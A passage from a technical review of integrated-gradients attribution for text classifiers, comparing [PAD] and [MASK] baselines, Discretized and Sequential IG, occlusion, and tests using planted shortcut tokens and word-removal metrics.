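[MASK] does better than [PAD] in all 27 comparisons. Comprehensiveness doubles on average, from 0.19 to 0.39, with the largest gains on the long IMDB reviews. The sufficiency gain for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes is negligible. In most settings, Enguehard's [PAD] figures are close to those Sanyal and Ren obtained for the same models, so the weak [PAD] results are not specific to his code. For DistilBERT on SST2, for example, Sanyal and Ren reported a comprehensiveness of 0.248 and a sufficiency of 0.275.

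DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which also compare the input with a baseline, likewise had higher comprehensiveness with [MASK] than with [PAD] in all nine settings. On IMDB with DistilBERT, DeepLIFT scored 0.117 with [MASK] and −0.005 with [PAD]. The negative score means that deleting DeepLIFT's top-scored words did not lower the predicted probability.

### Which token the removal tests insert

These results depend on what the tests put in place of the removed words, because a removal test can favour a baseline built from the token it inserts.

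Sanyal and Ren describe replacing the top-scored words with "zero padding" for log-odds, deleting them for comprehensiveness, and deleting all the other words for sufficiency. Enguehard writes only that the tests mask words, but his results indicate what he inserted. One of his comparison methods, gradient multiplied by input, uses no baseline, so its word scores should be the same in the [PAD] and [MASK] experiments. On Rotten Tomatoes, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same in both, to within rounding, for all three models, but its log-odds change from −0.152 to −0.257 for DistilBERT, from −0.211 to −0.121 for RoBERTa, and from −0.806 to −0.438 for BERT.

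The log-odds differed even though the experiments used the same models and removed the same words. The most likely explanation is that the log-odds test inserts whichever token is the baseline, while the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests delete words as Sanyal and Ren describe. Results on SST2 and IMDB are similar, but RoBERTa's comprehensiveness and sufficiency also shift a little there, so the token may not be the only thing that changed between the experiments.

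A test that replaces one word and measures the drop in output favours the IG baseline that uses the same replacement token. Suppose a model multiplies the values of two words, 3 and 2, so the output is 6. With a baseline token of value 1, IG gives the words scores of 3 and 2. With a baseline token of value −1, it gives them 2 and 3, which reverses their ranking. Replacing each word in turn with the first token lowers the output by 4 and 3, and replacing each with the second token lowers it by 8 and 9, so the test matches the IG ranking for whichever token it uses.

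| Word replaced | Drop if the test inserts 1 | Drop if the test inserts −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The word worth 3 | 4 | 8 |
| The word worth 2 | 3 | 9 |

The word worth 3 is the better choice if the test inserts 1, and the word worth 2 is better if it inserts −1. IG ranks the better word first when its baseline matches the inserted value. Neither ranking is wrong, but each baseline does better on the test that uses its own token.

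Deletion isn't perfectly neutral either. Deleting a word from this product is the same as replacing it with 1, so a deletion test would favour the baseline of 1. In an encoder, deletion also shortens the text and shifts later words to earlier positions. Still, a deleted word probably resembles padding more than a mask, since the network normally ignores padding. If deletion favours either token, it is probably [PAD], yet [MASK] won those tests.

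The log-odds column is therefore weak evidence for [MASK], and the case for it rests on the other two columns. They show that in these nine classifiers, deleting the words that IG picked with [MASK] lowered the prediction more. They test only the choice of the top 20% of words, not the individual scores, and all the texts are English film reviews. A fairer log-odds test would insert the same token whichever baseline IG used, or score every baseline once with each token.

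Enguehard's Sequential IG, which replaces one word at a time, scores about equally well with either token in most settings. For DistilBERT on SST2, its comprehensiveness is 0.466 with [PAD] and 0.473 with [MASK]. This suggests that the problem with [PAD] comes more from filling a whole text with it than from the token's vector.

### Four baselines on a RoBERTa model

A later experiment on a different task gave evidence against using [MASK] as the baseline. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) explained BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (a focus on setting and reaching goals). Scores can be positive or negative, and zero is neutral. They compared four baselines, which were zero, [PAD], [MASK] and the average of RoBERTa's input embeddings, and kept the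 classification, separator and original padding tokens fixed. The texts were 1,600 tweets about Covid-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDB reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression, and 300 very short tweets. IG used 300 steps.

The choice of baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But [MASK] came last on both measures in all four datasets, at least when the tests removed or kept a small share of the words, and Aghababaei and colleagues found the gap statistically significant. The other three baselines performed about equally well. The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether the tests deleted words or replaced them with [MASK]. If they used [MASK], that would have favoured the [MASK] baseline, so it can't explain why that baseline came last.

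One possible reason for the conflict with Enguehard's results is how each study ranks words. Aghababaei and colleagues rank them by the absolute size of their scores, so a word that lowers the output can rank as high as one that raises it. In the linear example of the previous section, changing the baseline altered the order by absolute size but not the signed order. If [MASK] shifted all the scores by a similar amount here, words with little influence would move up the ranking and displace words that matter. This is a guess, because the paper reports no results for signed rankings. The tasks also differ, and a baseline that suits a sentiment classifier may not suit a model of agency.

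The outputs at the baseline also differ from the 2024 figures. With [MASK], BERTAgent's output stayed fairly constant as texts got longer, but the zero baseline was closer to neutral at every length. [PAD] and the average embedding produced a peak for short texts and high values for long ones. The zero baseline was better than both, except between about 10 and 20 tokens. (Since zero and [PAD] gave different outputs, the [PAD] vector in this model can't be a row of zeros.)

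These outputs did not predict the removal results. The average embedding gave the output furthest from neutral on long texts, but it did as well as zero and better than [MASK] on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline partly because it had a low approximation error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the total that completeness requires. [MASK] had the lowest error, zero was slightly worse, and [PAD] and the average were the worst. Approximation error deserves little weight in choosing a baseline, because a user can reduce it by adding steps. When Enguehard went from 50 to 250 steps for BERT on SST2 with [MASK], the error fell from 0.304 to 0.055, while comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

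## Paths that stay close to real words and sentences

The comparison of [PAD] and [MASK] changed where IG's path starts, but other researchers have changed the path itself. Discretized IG (2021) and Uniform Discretized IG (2024) bend it to pass near real words, while Sequential IG (2023) varies one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence as written.

These methods address two objections to IG's straight-line path. Sanyal and Ren object that the points along it do not correspond to words. In training, a language model processes only embeddings from its vocabulary, so its gradients at a blend of "good" and [PAD] may be a poor guide to how it treats "good". Enguehard objects that IG changes all the words at once, so the blends form a sentence that may have no clear meaning, or a different meaning from the original.

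A small model of negation shows how the second problem can distort a score. Suppose a sentiment model multiplies a value for "not" by a value for "good". "Good" has the value 2 and a baseline of 0. "Not" has the value −1, which reverses the sentiment, and a baseline of 1, which leaves it unchanged. The output for "not good" is −2, but a quarter of the way along the straight path both values are 0.5, so the output is +0.25, as if the text were mildly favourable. "Good" raises the output on the first half of the path and lowers it by the same amount on the second half, so IG gives "good" 0 and "not" −2, even though "good" only lowers the output in the actual sentence.

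### How Discretized IG builds its path

Discretized IG builds a separate path for each word, starting at the word's embedding and working back towards the baseline one point at a time.

It begins with an anchor search, which picks a real word from the current position's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, limited to 500 in the main DistilBERT experiment. The anchor usually can't be used unchanged as a point on the path, because Sanyal and Ren require the path to be monotonic. Each coordinate must move between its value in the word and its value in the baseline without overshooting or turning back.

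The algorithm therefore corrects the anchor. It keeps every coordinate that lies between the word's value and the baseline's value, and replaces every other coordinate with the word's value moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of steps. The corrected anchor becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the neighbours of the uncorrected anchor.

Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy picks the neighbour that the correction would move least, and MaxCount picks the one with the most coordinates already in range. The two rules can disagree. One example has a word at (4, 4, 4), a baseline at (0, 0, 0) and m = 4, so the correction sets a coordinate to 3.

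| Neighbour | Coordinates in range | After correction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 9) | 2 | (3, 2, 3) | 6 |
| (3, 4.5, 4.5) | 1 | (3, 3, 3) | 2.12 |

MaxCount uses the first neighbour and Greedy uses the second. In both cases, the corrected point may not correspond to a word, so the path passes near words but not necessarily through them.

The attribution is again a sum of slopes times changes:

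DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ [∂F(xᵏ) / ∂xᵢ] × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

where xᵏ is the k-th point, counted from the baseline. On a straight path with even spacing, every change equals (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m and the formula reduces to plain IG. On the bent path the changes differ from step to step.

Sanyal and Ren define the word-approximation error to check whether the path stays near words. For each point on a word's path, they measure the distance to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, then average these distances. The error for a sentence is the average over its words. A path made only of real words would have an error of zero.

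### Whether closeness to words explains the gains

For DistilBERT on SST2, with [PAD] as the baseline, Discretized IG with MaxCount cut the word-approximation error from 0.344 to 0.227. Log-odds improved from −0.950 to −1.259, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency also improved. Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat its comparison methods in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. When people ranked highlighted explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets, they preferred Discretized IG to plain IG, though this ranking measures how convincing the highlights look rather than how faithful they are.

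The gains are real in these tests, but it is much less clear that staying closer to real words caused them. In the ninth setting, RoBERTa on IMDB, the approximation error also fell, from 0.708 to 0.484 with Greedy and 0.470 with MaxCount, but the log-odds got worse, rising from −0.733 to −0.683 and −0.470 respectively. The correlation between approximation error and log-odds averaged 0.32 over the nine settings, and each setting's correlation was calculated from only three methods.

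Varying the size of the neighbourhood tests more directly whether closeness to words causes the improvement. With 30 neighbours instead of 500, the approximation error for DistilBERT on SST2 rose from 0.227 to 0.310, most of the way back to plain IG's 0.344, but the log-odds were no worse (−1.263 against −1.259). If closeness to words were the cause, this change should have removed much of the improvement.

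Random anchors also did surprisingly well. Sanyal and Ren tried picking anchors at random from the entire vocabulary and got a log-odds of −0.834 for DistilBERT on IMDB, compared with −0.446 for plain IG and −0.878 for the best version of their method. They take this as evidence that being near any word helps. But log-odds is the only metric they report for the random paths, and the correction may have moved those anchors far from the words they came from.

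The bent path also makes the sum harder to compute accurately. Adding steps reduces the approximation error in plain IG, but here it adds anchors and lengthens the path. For DistilBERT on SST2, the error grew from 2.3% with 10 steps to 11.0% with 300. Sanyal and Ren reduce the error by inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Doing this three times cut the error at 30 steps from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the log-odds worsened from −1.259 to −1.181, which erased about a quarter of the advantage over plain IG.

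No choice of anchors can fully reconcile completeness with staying close to real words. Completeness depends on summing gradients along a continuous path, and a continuous path between two word embeddings must pass through points that aren't words. A few points near words give only a rough sum, and the extra points needed to make it accurate are blends of words.

### Uniform Discretized IG

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) changes how the 2021 method spaces its points. The 2021 method starts each anchor search from the previous anchor, so the path can drift from the straight line between word and baseline, and the points can bunch together. The 2024 method first marks equally spaced points on that line. For each point, it finds the nearest words, picks an anchor with Greedy or MaxCount, and applies the same monotonic correction. The resulting path still bends but can't stray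 as far from the line.

Compared with Discretized IG, this reduced the median gap between the attributions and the total that completeness requires from 110% to 15% for BERT on IMDB, and from 33% to 25% for DistilBERT on SST2. These errors are still large. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average gap of under 5% for their method with DistilBERT on SST2, and the 2024 paper does not explain the difference.

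The search makes the method about six times as slow as plain IG with the same number of steps, while Discretized IG is twice as slow. However, the method doesn't seem to need many steps. On Rotten Tomatoes with BERT, it reached a log-odds of −1.128 with 10 steps, while plain IG reached −0.936 with 60 steps in the same time.

On SST2 with DistilBERT, the new method's log-odds was −1.653, compared with −0.950 for plain IG. The new method used [MASK] as its baseline, while the plain IG figures are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], on all three measures and for both DistilBERT and BERT. The comparison therefore changes both the path and the baseline, and the baseline alone could account for the improvement. The paper gives no results for a straight path from [MASK] and doesn't report word-approximation error.

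### Sequential IG and the straight path from the mask token

Enguehard's experiments provide the missing comparison. The table shows the three studies' results for DistilBERT on SST2. The studies may have inserted different tokens in their log-odds tests, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are safer to compare across years.

| Method | Baseline | Year of test | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
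|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | [PAD] | 2021 | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 |
| Discretized IG (MaxCount) | [PAD] | 2021 | −1.259 | 0.307 | 0.241 |
| Uniform Discretized IG | [MASK] | 2024 | −1.653 | 0.389 | 0.165 |
| Discretized IG (Greedy) | [MASK] | 2023 | −1.69 | 0.384 | 0.167 |
| Plain IG | [MASK] | 2023 | −1.96 | 0.445 | 0.151 |
| Sequential IG | [MASK] | 2023 | −2.02 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

With [MASK] as the baseline, the straight path did better than either path that stays close to real words. This held for more than one model. Across Enguehard's nine settings and three measures, Discretized IG beat plain IG in 25 of 27 comparisons when both used [PAD], but in only 1 of 27 when both used [MASK]. His average comprehensiveness scores show why.

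| Method | Average with [PAD] | Average with [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized IG | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential IG | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The choice of baseline token hardly affects Discretized IG, perhaps because its path grows outwards from the word and depends less on the intended endpoint. Using [PAD] therefore did little harm, but using [MASK] also brought little improvement.

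Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. The removal tests seem to support this, since changing the baseline token improved plain IG far more than bending the path did. But they don't prove that blended embeddings are harmless. The line from [MASK] might run closer to real words than the line from [PAD], and Enguehard did not measure the word-approximation error of either.

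Sequential IG had the best scores in most settings, beating plain IG with [MASK] in 23 of 27 comparisons. It deals with the complaint about meaningless sentences by giving every word its own baseline sentence. Let x⁽ⁱ⁾ be the original text with only word i replaced by [MASK], and let b be the embedding of [MASK]. For coordinate j of word i,

SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾)) / ∂xᵢⱼ] dα

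The path runs from the sentence with one word masked to the full sentence, and every other word keeps its real embedding along the whole path. The user sums over the coordinates, repeats the calculation for each word, and then divides all the word scores by their norm. In the negation example, "good" now gets −2 before this division because "not" is fully present throughout.

Sequential IG needs a separate path for every word, so a text of N words takes N times as long as with plain IG. Explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on one GPU. Enguehard suggests using fewer steps. For BERT on SST2, Sequential IG with 10 steps took about as long as plain IG with 250, and still had higher comprehensiveness (0.373 against 0.352).

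It also loses completeness for the sentence as a whole. In the negation example, the score for "not" is −4, since the output falls from 2 to −2 when "not" replaces its mask. The two scores sum to −6, but the output for the input is only 2 lower than the output with both words masked, because both scores include the effect of combining the words. More steps can't close this gap. For BERT on SST2, Enguehard found that it stayed close to 5 with either 10 or 50 steps, many times the gap for plain IG.

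### Whether a path has to be monotonic

Appendix C of *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues mathematically, without an experiment, that paths need not be monotonic. Sanyal and Ren had required monotonic paths, saying that the sum approximates the integral only if each coordinate moves in one direction. Enguehard points out that only the position along the path has to advance. The coordinates can turn back because the sum multiplies each slope by a signed change, so a detour cancels out.

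For example, let F(x) = x², and let the path go from 0 up to 3 and back to 2. The first stretch contributes 9 and the second −5. The total is 4, the same as on the direct path from 0 to 2.

If this is right, and the calculus behind it is standard, Discretized IG could drop its correction and use actual words as its points, which would reduce the word-approximation error to zero. However, the large jumps between points would again make the sum inaccurate. In the example, using only the points 0, 3 and 2 and taking the slope at the start of each jump, as Discretized IG does, gives 0 × 3 + 6 × (−1) = −6 instead of 4. A path doesn't need to be monotonic to satisfy completeness, but one that doubles back is longer and needs more points for the same accuracy.

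### Sequential IG gives the effect of masking one word

Enguehard states a completeness equation for each word:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

The left side is the score of word i before the final division. The right side is the model's output for the full text minus its output when [MASK] replaces word i. The path does not appear on the right side, so whichever path is used, the exact score is the change in output from masking that one word.

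This is ordinary completeness on a path where only word i changes, so the attributions to its coordinates must sum to the difference between the two outputs.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so a user can get the same ranking by running the model once on the full text and once more for each word, with that word masked. For a 25-word sentence, this takes 26 runs and no gradients, whereas Sequential IG with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradient calculations. Each masked input must match the starting point of that word's path exactly, with the same token in the same position and the same attention mask.

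The two procedures differ only by integration error, and the direct one has none. When Enguehard reduced the number of steps from 50 to 10, comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2 fell from 0.392 to 0.373. Both settings approximate scores that could each have been computed exactly with a single masked run.

Masking one word at a time is an older method, usually called occlusion or leave-one-out. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) had already used both occlusion and plain IG, each with [MASK], to explain models that answer questions about a text. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* is good evidence that scoring words by masking them one at a time works well in these classifiers. It did not compare its method with occlusion, so it gives no evidence that the path contributes anything.

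The equation also implies that Sequential IG gives equal scores to two identical words that play interchangeable roles, contrary to the paper's Appendix A, which says the scores can differ. Enguehard's example is a model with F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₂, x₁) and two equal words. The model ignores the order of the words, so masking the first gives the same output as masking the second, and the two scores are equal.

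### What the path still decides

As long as only one word moves, its exact total is the same along every path, so a bent path through real words would give the same score as a straight one. Enguehard's code includes a combination of Discretized and Sequential IG, and with enough points its word scores should converge to those of Sequential IG alone. The path still affects how the total is divided among the embedding's coordinates, so it matters if a user takes the norm of a word's attribution vector instead of the signed sum. But few readers care about single coordinates, and the norm has the defects described earlier.

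Sequential IG's advantage must then come from its baseline. Plain IG compares the text with a row of masks, while Sequential IG compares it with copies that are each missing one word. Enguehard's objection to meaningless sentences still applies to plain IG, where the blends between the masks and the text affect each word's share of the total. In Sequential IG, the points between the baseline and the text don't affect the exact word scores, however meaningful they are.

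When all the words move together, the attributions depend on the path, and they are sometimes more useful than the result of masking one word. For example, a review might call a film "brilliant" and "wonderful", where either word is enough for the classifier to label the review positive. If each word has the value 1 and a baseline of 0, the output can be modeled as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). This is 1 for the full text, still 1 with either word masked, and 0 with both masked. Plain IG gives each word ½, while sequential IG gives both words 0, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

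Plain IG can also take less compute than masking on long texts. The number of gradient calculations depends on the number of steps, not the number of words, so a 300-word review takes 50 gradient calculations with IG and 301 model runs with masking. A gradient calculation takes more compute than a plain run, but probably not six times as much.

Masking one word can also produce out-of-distribution text, and this affects Sequential IG because it starts from the same masked sentence. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes training the classifier to handle masked words, so that masked sentences are in-distribution.

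### Later tests and successors

In an independent test in 2025, moving one word at a time brought little benefit. Aghababaei and colleagues compared plain and Sequential IG on their agency model, using zero embeddings as the baseline for both. Sequential IG improved comprehensiveness only on texts of up to about 10 tokens, and did not improve sufficiency. It took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for plain IG. They left out Discretized IG because it takes a lot of computation and had shown no consistent gain on RoBERTa. Their result suggests that Enguehard's gains may not carry over to other classifiers, though it doesn't directly contradict his result, since the task and the baseline both differ.

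Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, tested Sequential IG and occlusion on six generative language models. Their faithfulness score compares each method with random attributions, and higher is better. On prompts that ask for a fact, occlusion averaged 0.46 and Sequential IG 0.26. On short biographies, the averages were 3.67 and 2.55. If both methods insert the same vector and sum the coordinates with their signs, their exact attributions must agree. The gap could therefore come from integration error, or from a difference in the baseline Sequential IG used, what occlusion put in place of a word, or how the software combined the coordinates. The paper does not state any of these three details.

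A matched comparison of Sequential IG and occlusion, on the same texts and with the same token and signed sums, is still missing, although it would be easy to run. Occlusion is still used as a comparison method, for example in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that occlusion doesn't need access to the model's gradients.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) introduces Geodesic IG, which bends the path to avoid regions where the model's output changes steeply. For inputs with few features, the method samples points, links each one to its neighbours, and finds the route with the least accumulated slope. For images, it starts from points on the straight line and adjusts them to balance low slopes against staying near the line. Geodesic IG beat plain IG on a synthetic dataset with two features and on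 photographs. Salek and Enguehard did not test it on text.

They also propose a stricter form of completeness, in which the absolute values of the attributions must add up to the absolute change in output. They claim that a path satisfies this exactly when it is a shortest path in their sense. The requirement suits text badly because words often push a prediction in opposite directions. In the linear sentiment model described earlier, with a zero baseline, "good" scores 2 and "dull" scores −1 on every path, so the absolute values add up to at least 3 while the output changes by 1. No path can meet the requirement there, so the claim can't hold in general.

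Work on newer language models has focused on the path's endpoints. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the path from a zero baseline distorts attributions in large generative models. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a straight path from the model's internal activations without the prompt to those with it, so the attributions add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses plain IG from [MASK] in a model trained to fill in masked text. Only the two ends of this path are states the model was trained on, since the points between them are still blends, although the paper describes the path as running through such states.

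## Tests with planted words whose importance is known

Most of the evidence on padding, masks and paths comes from removing words and measuring the change in the prediction. These tests can't show which baseline is right, because they also have to define an absent word and may favour a baseline that uses the same definition.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a favourable film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", in which IG ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing these three words with [UNK] lowered the probability of a positive label from 99.1% to 71.7%, but deleting them lowered it only to 88.0%. The classifier and the three words are the same in both cases, so the 16-point gap comes entirely from how the words were removed.

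Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the problem to inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only [MASK], an input that never occurred in this training, so the output depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Suppose two copies of the classifier both give "superb" a 95% probability of being positive, but give [MASK] alone 20% and 80%. The importance of "superb", measured as the drop in probability, is then 0.75 in the first copy and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

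Hase and colleagues object to out-of-distribution inputs because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and on these inputs it partly reflects something else. They reject the more common objection, that the prediction may have fallen only because the input was unusual. For a given trained model, replacing the words did cause the fall, and a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

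### How the planted-word test works

An experimenter can test an attribution method without removing words by training a model whose most important words are known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues designed such a test for models that sort texts into two classes.

1. They choose a shortcut, a simple rule by which special tokens determine the label. In the single-token rule, #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1. In the token-in-context rule, this holds only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.
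2. They copy real texts, insert the special tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger. The special tokens are new to the vocabulary, so no ordinary text contradicts the rule.
3. For the two-token rules, they also scatter single special tokens through some of the original texts without changing the labels. The model then has to learn the combination.
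4. They train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. They rank the tokens of each test text by attribution and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts. For example, sentiment classifiers often learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means little and the order matters.

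The fourth step is to verify that the model uses the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues planted the three rules in SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each combination. Accuracy on the shortcut texts averaged 99.95% for the LSTMs and 99.91% for BERT, and never fell below 99.7%. Models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. They picked the shortcut at random, so it contradicted the text's own label about half the time, but the models still predicted the label the shortcut indicated. On ordinary texts, the mixed training lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

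Precision is the share of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. If a planted pair ranks 1st and 40th, precision is 0.5. The mean rank measures how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find every planted token. For this pair, the reader must go to position 40.

### Eight configurations of IG

Bastings and colleagues used IG to explain either the logit or the probability, with a zero or a mask baseline and 100 or 1,000 steps. The LSTM has no mask token, so they used [UNK] instead. The table shows precision with 100 steps, and each cell lists the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair results in that order.

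| Model, output | Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, logit | Zero | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, logit | [UNK] | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.78 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, probability | Zero | 0.93, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.78, 0.66, 0.76 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, probability | [UNK] | 1.00, 0.82, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.70, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.64, 0.63 | 0.80 |
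| BERT, logit | Zero | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BERT, logit | [MASK] | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.65 |
| BERT, probability | Zero | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BERT, probability | [MASK] | 0.48, 0.37, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.34, 0.48 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.29 | 0.43 |

Using 1,000 steps changed precision by 0.03 or less in all but two results. Both were token-in-context results for BERT with probabilities and [MASK], where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

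No baseline is best in every test. For BERT's logit, [MASK] is better than zero in seven of nine tests and equal in two, but for BERT's probability, zero is better in six. For the LSTM's logit, zero is much better on the two-token rules in toxic comments, while [UNK] is better on the token-in-context rule in SST2. [PAD] is even less consistent. With BERT's logit on SST2, it scores higher than [MASK] on the single-token rule (0.79 against 0.71) but only 0.14 on the ordered pair. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

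The choice of output matters because the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. IG attributions for the probability therefore come almost entirely from the part of the path where p is not close to 0 or 1. That part may be short, which would explain why extra steps helped in some of these tests.

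Oddly, none of the nine zero-baseline results for BERT changes between the logit and the probability or between 100 and 1,000 steps, and all nine match the results for gradient multiplied by input, which uses no path. This is probably because BERT rescales embeddings. If the experiment scaled down the whole embedding after the position was added, BERT would have undone the change at every step. For example, BERT rescales both (4, −4) and (1, −1) to (1, −1). The model would then have received the original text all along the path, so IG would have to rank the words exactly as gradient multiplied by input does.

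In that case, each token's score would measure the effect of changing only the length of its vector. This effect is practically zero, so the ranking would depend heavily on rounding errors. Bastings and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but if it is correct, the BERT results are no evidence against a zero baseline that keeps the position embeddings, and only weak evidence for [MASK].

The best method for BERT used no baseline and ranked tokens by the length (norm) of the plain gradient. Its precision was between 0.87 and 1.00, matching or beating every IG configuration in all nine tests. Bastings and colleagues recommend it for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. It did much worse on the LSTM, with precision of about 0.5 on the two-token rules. Because a norm has no sign, it also can't show whether a token counts for or against a prediction.

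IG's mean rank shows another weakness. With BERT's logit and the [MASK] baseline, precision on the token-in-context rule in IMDB was 0.62, but the mean rank was 110. IG often placed one planted token near the top and the other far down the ranking, so a developer reading the top ten words would have learned only half of the rule.

### From planted tokens to ordinary text

Sarpong and Commey consider the protocol important because a planted shortcut shows what the model relies on, whereas evidence marked by people shows only what a person would rely on. If a method misses a token that controls nearly every prediction, developers shouldn't use that method to look for such tokens in that kind of model.

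Good results are harder to generalize. In an ordinary review, many words each contribute a little, and there is no known correct ranking. The test also checks only the top of the ranking, so a method could score 1.00 and still get the sizes of the attributions wrong. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a result for a model trained on altered data may not hold for the model a user wants to explain. The gap between the LSTM and BERT in the table supports their objection.

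In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted something closer to a natural shortcut by inserting actors' names into IMDB reviews. One name always came with a positive label and another with a negative one. They then trained GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, to classify the reviews. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the name paired with the negative label lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, so it influenced many predictions but did not control all of them.

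Eshuijs and colleagues then scored the "negative" actor's name and a random neutral name in the same 1,000 positive reviews. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a planted name scores higher than a neutral one, where guessing gives 0.5. IG separated the names worse than LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. IG also did worse than a new method that follows label information through the model's attention heads. They developed the new method by studying this same shortcut, so its success is less surprising than LIME's.

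*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used pairs of texts that differ by a known change in sentiment. It attributed predictions to internal features of GPT-2 Small, extracted with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Attribution detected inserted sentiment fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792, but did little better than chance on deletions, with an AUROC of 0.520.

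The black-pixel problem may explain part of this failure for IG. Deleting a word can leave the features it activated at zero, the same value as in a zero baseline.

### Masked texts as unfamiliar inputs

Planted tokens can't show which words matter in ordinary text, so experimenters still need removal tests. Crothers and colleagues examined how these tests can mislead. They ranked words by IG with a zero baseline and 30 steps, then replaced them with [UNK] one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. Fidelity is 1 minus the average share of words replaced, so it is high when replacing a few words changes the class. A text whose class never changes gets the lowest possible score.

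On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, two classifiers of nearly equal quality got very different results.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Classification quality (F1) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Comments whose class never changed | 9% | 86% |

Fidelity here depends mostly on which class each model assigns to a text full of [UNK] tokens, so it doesn't show that RoBERTa is harder to explain. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic, but a classifier scores badly when its prediction stays the same. The averages also imply that, among comments whose class did change, the change came after hiding about 16% of the words for RoBERTa and about 67% for BERT.

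Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors before and after masking to see how unusual the masked texts were. The vectors moved further from those of ordinary texts as more words were masked. On SST2, where the sampled texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking two important words moved a text far outside the training data. They infer that this unfamiliarity makes the predictions erratic, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of lost information.

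They still accept such tests for comparing explanations of the same model. That is safer than comparing models, but not fully safe for comparing baselines, because two baselines select different words and the texts that remain may be unfamiliar to the model in different ways.

### Fine-tuning on masked texts

The proposed remedy is to include masked texts in training so that they are familiar to the model. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but made the models much more robust to missing words. It also helped more than choosing a better replacement for the removed words.

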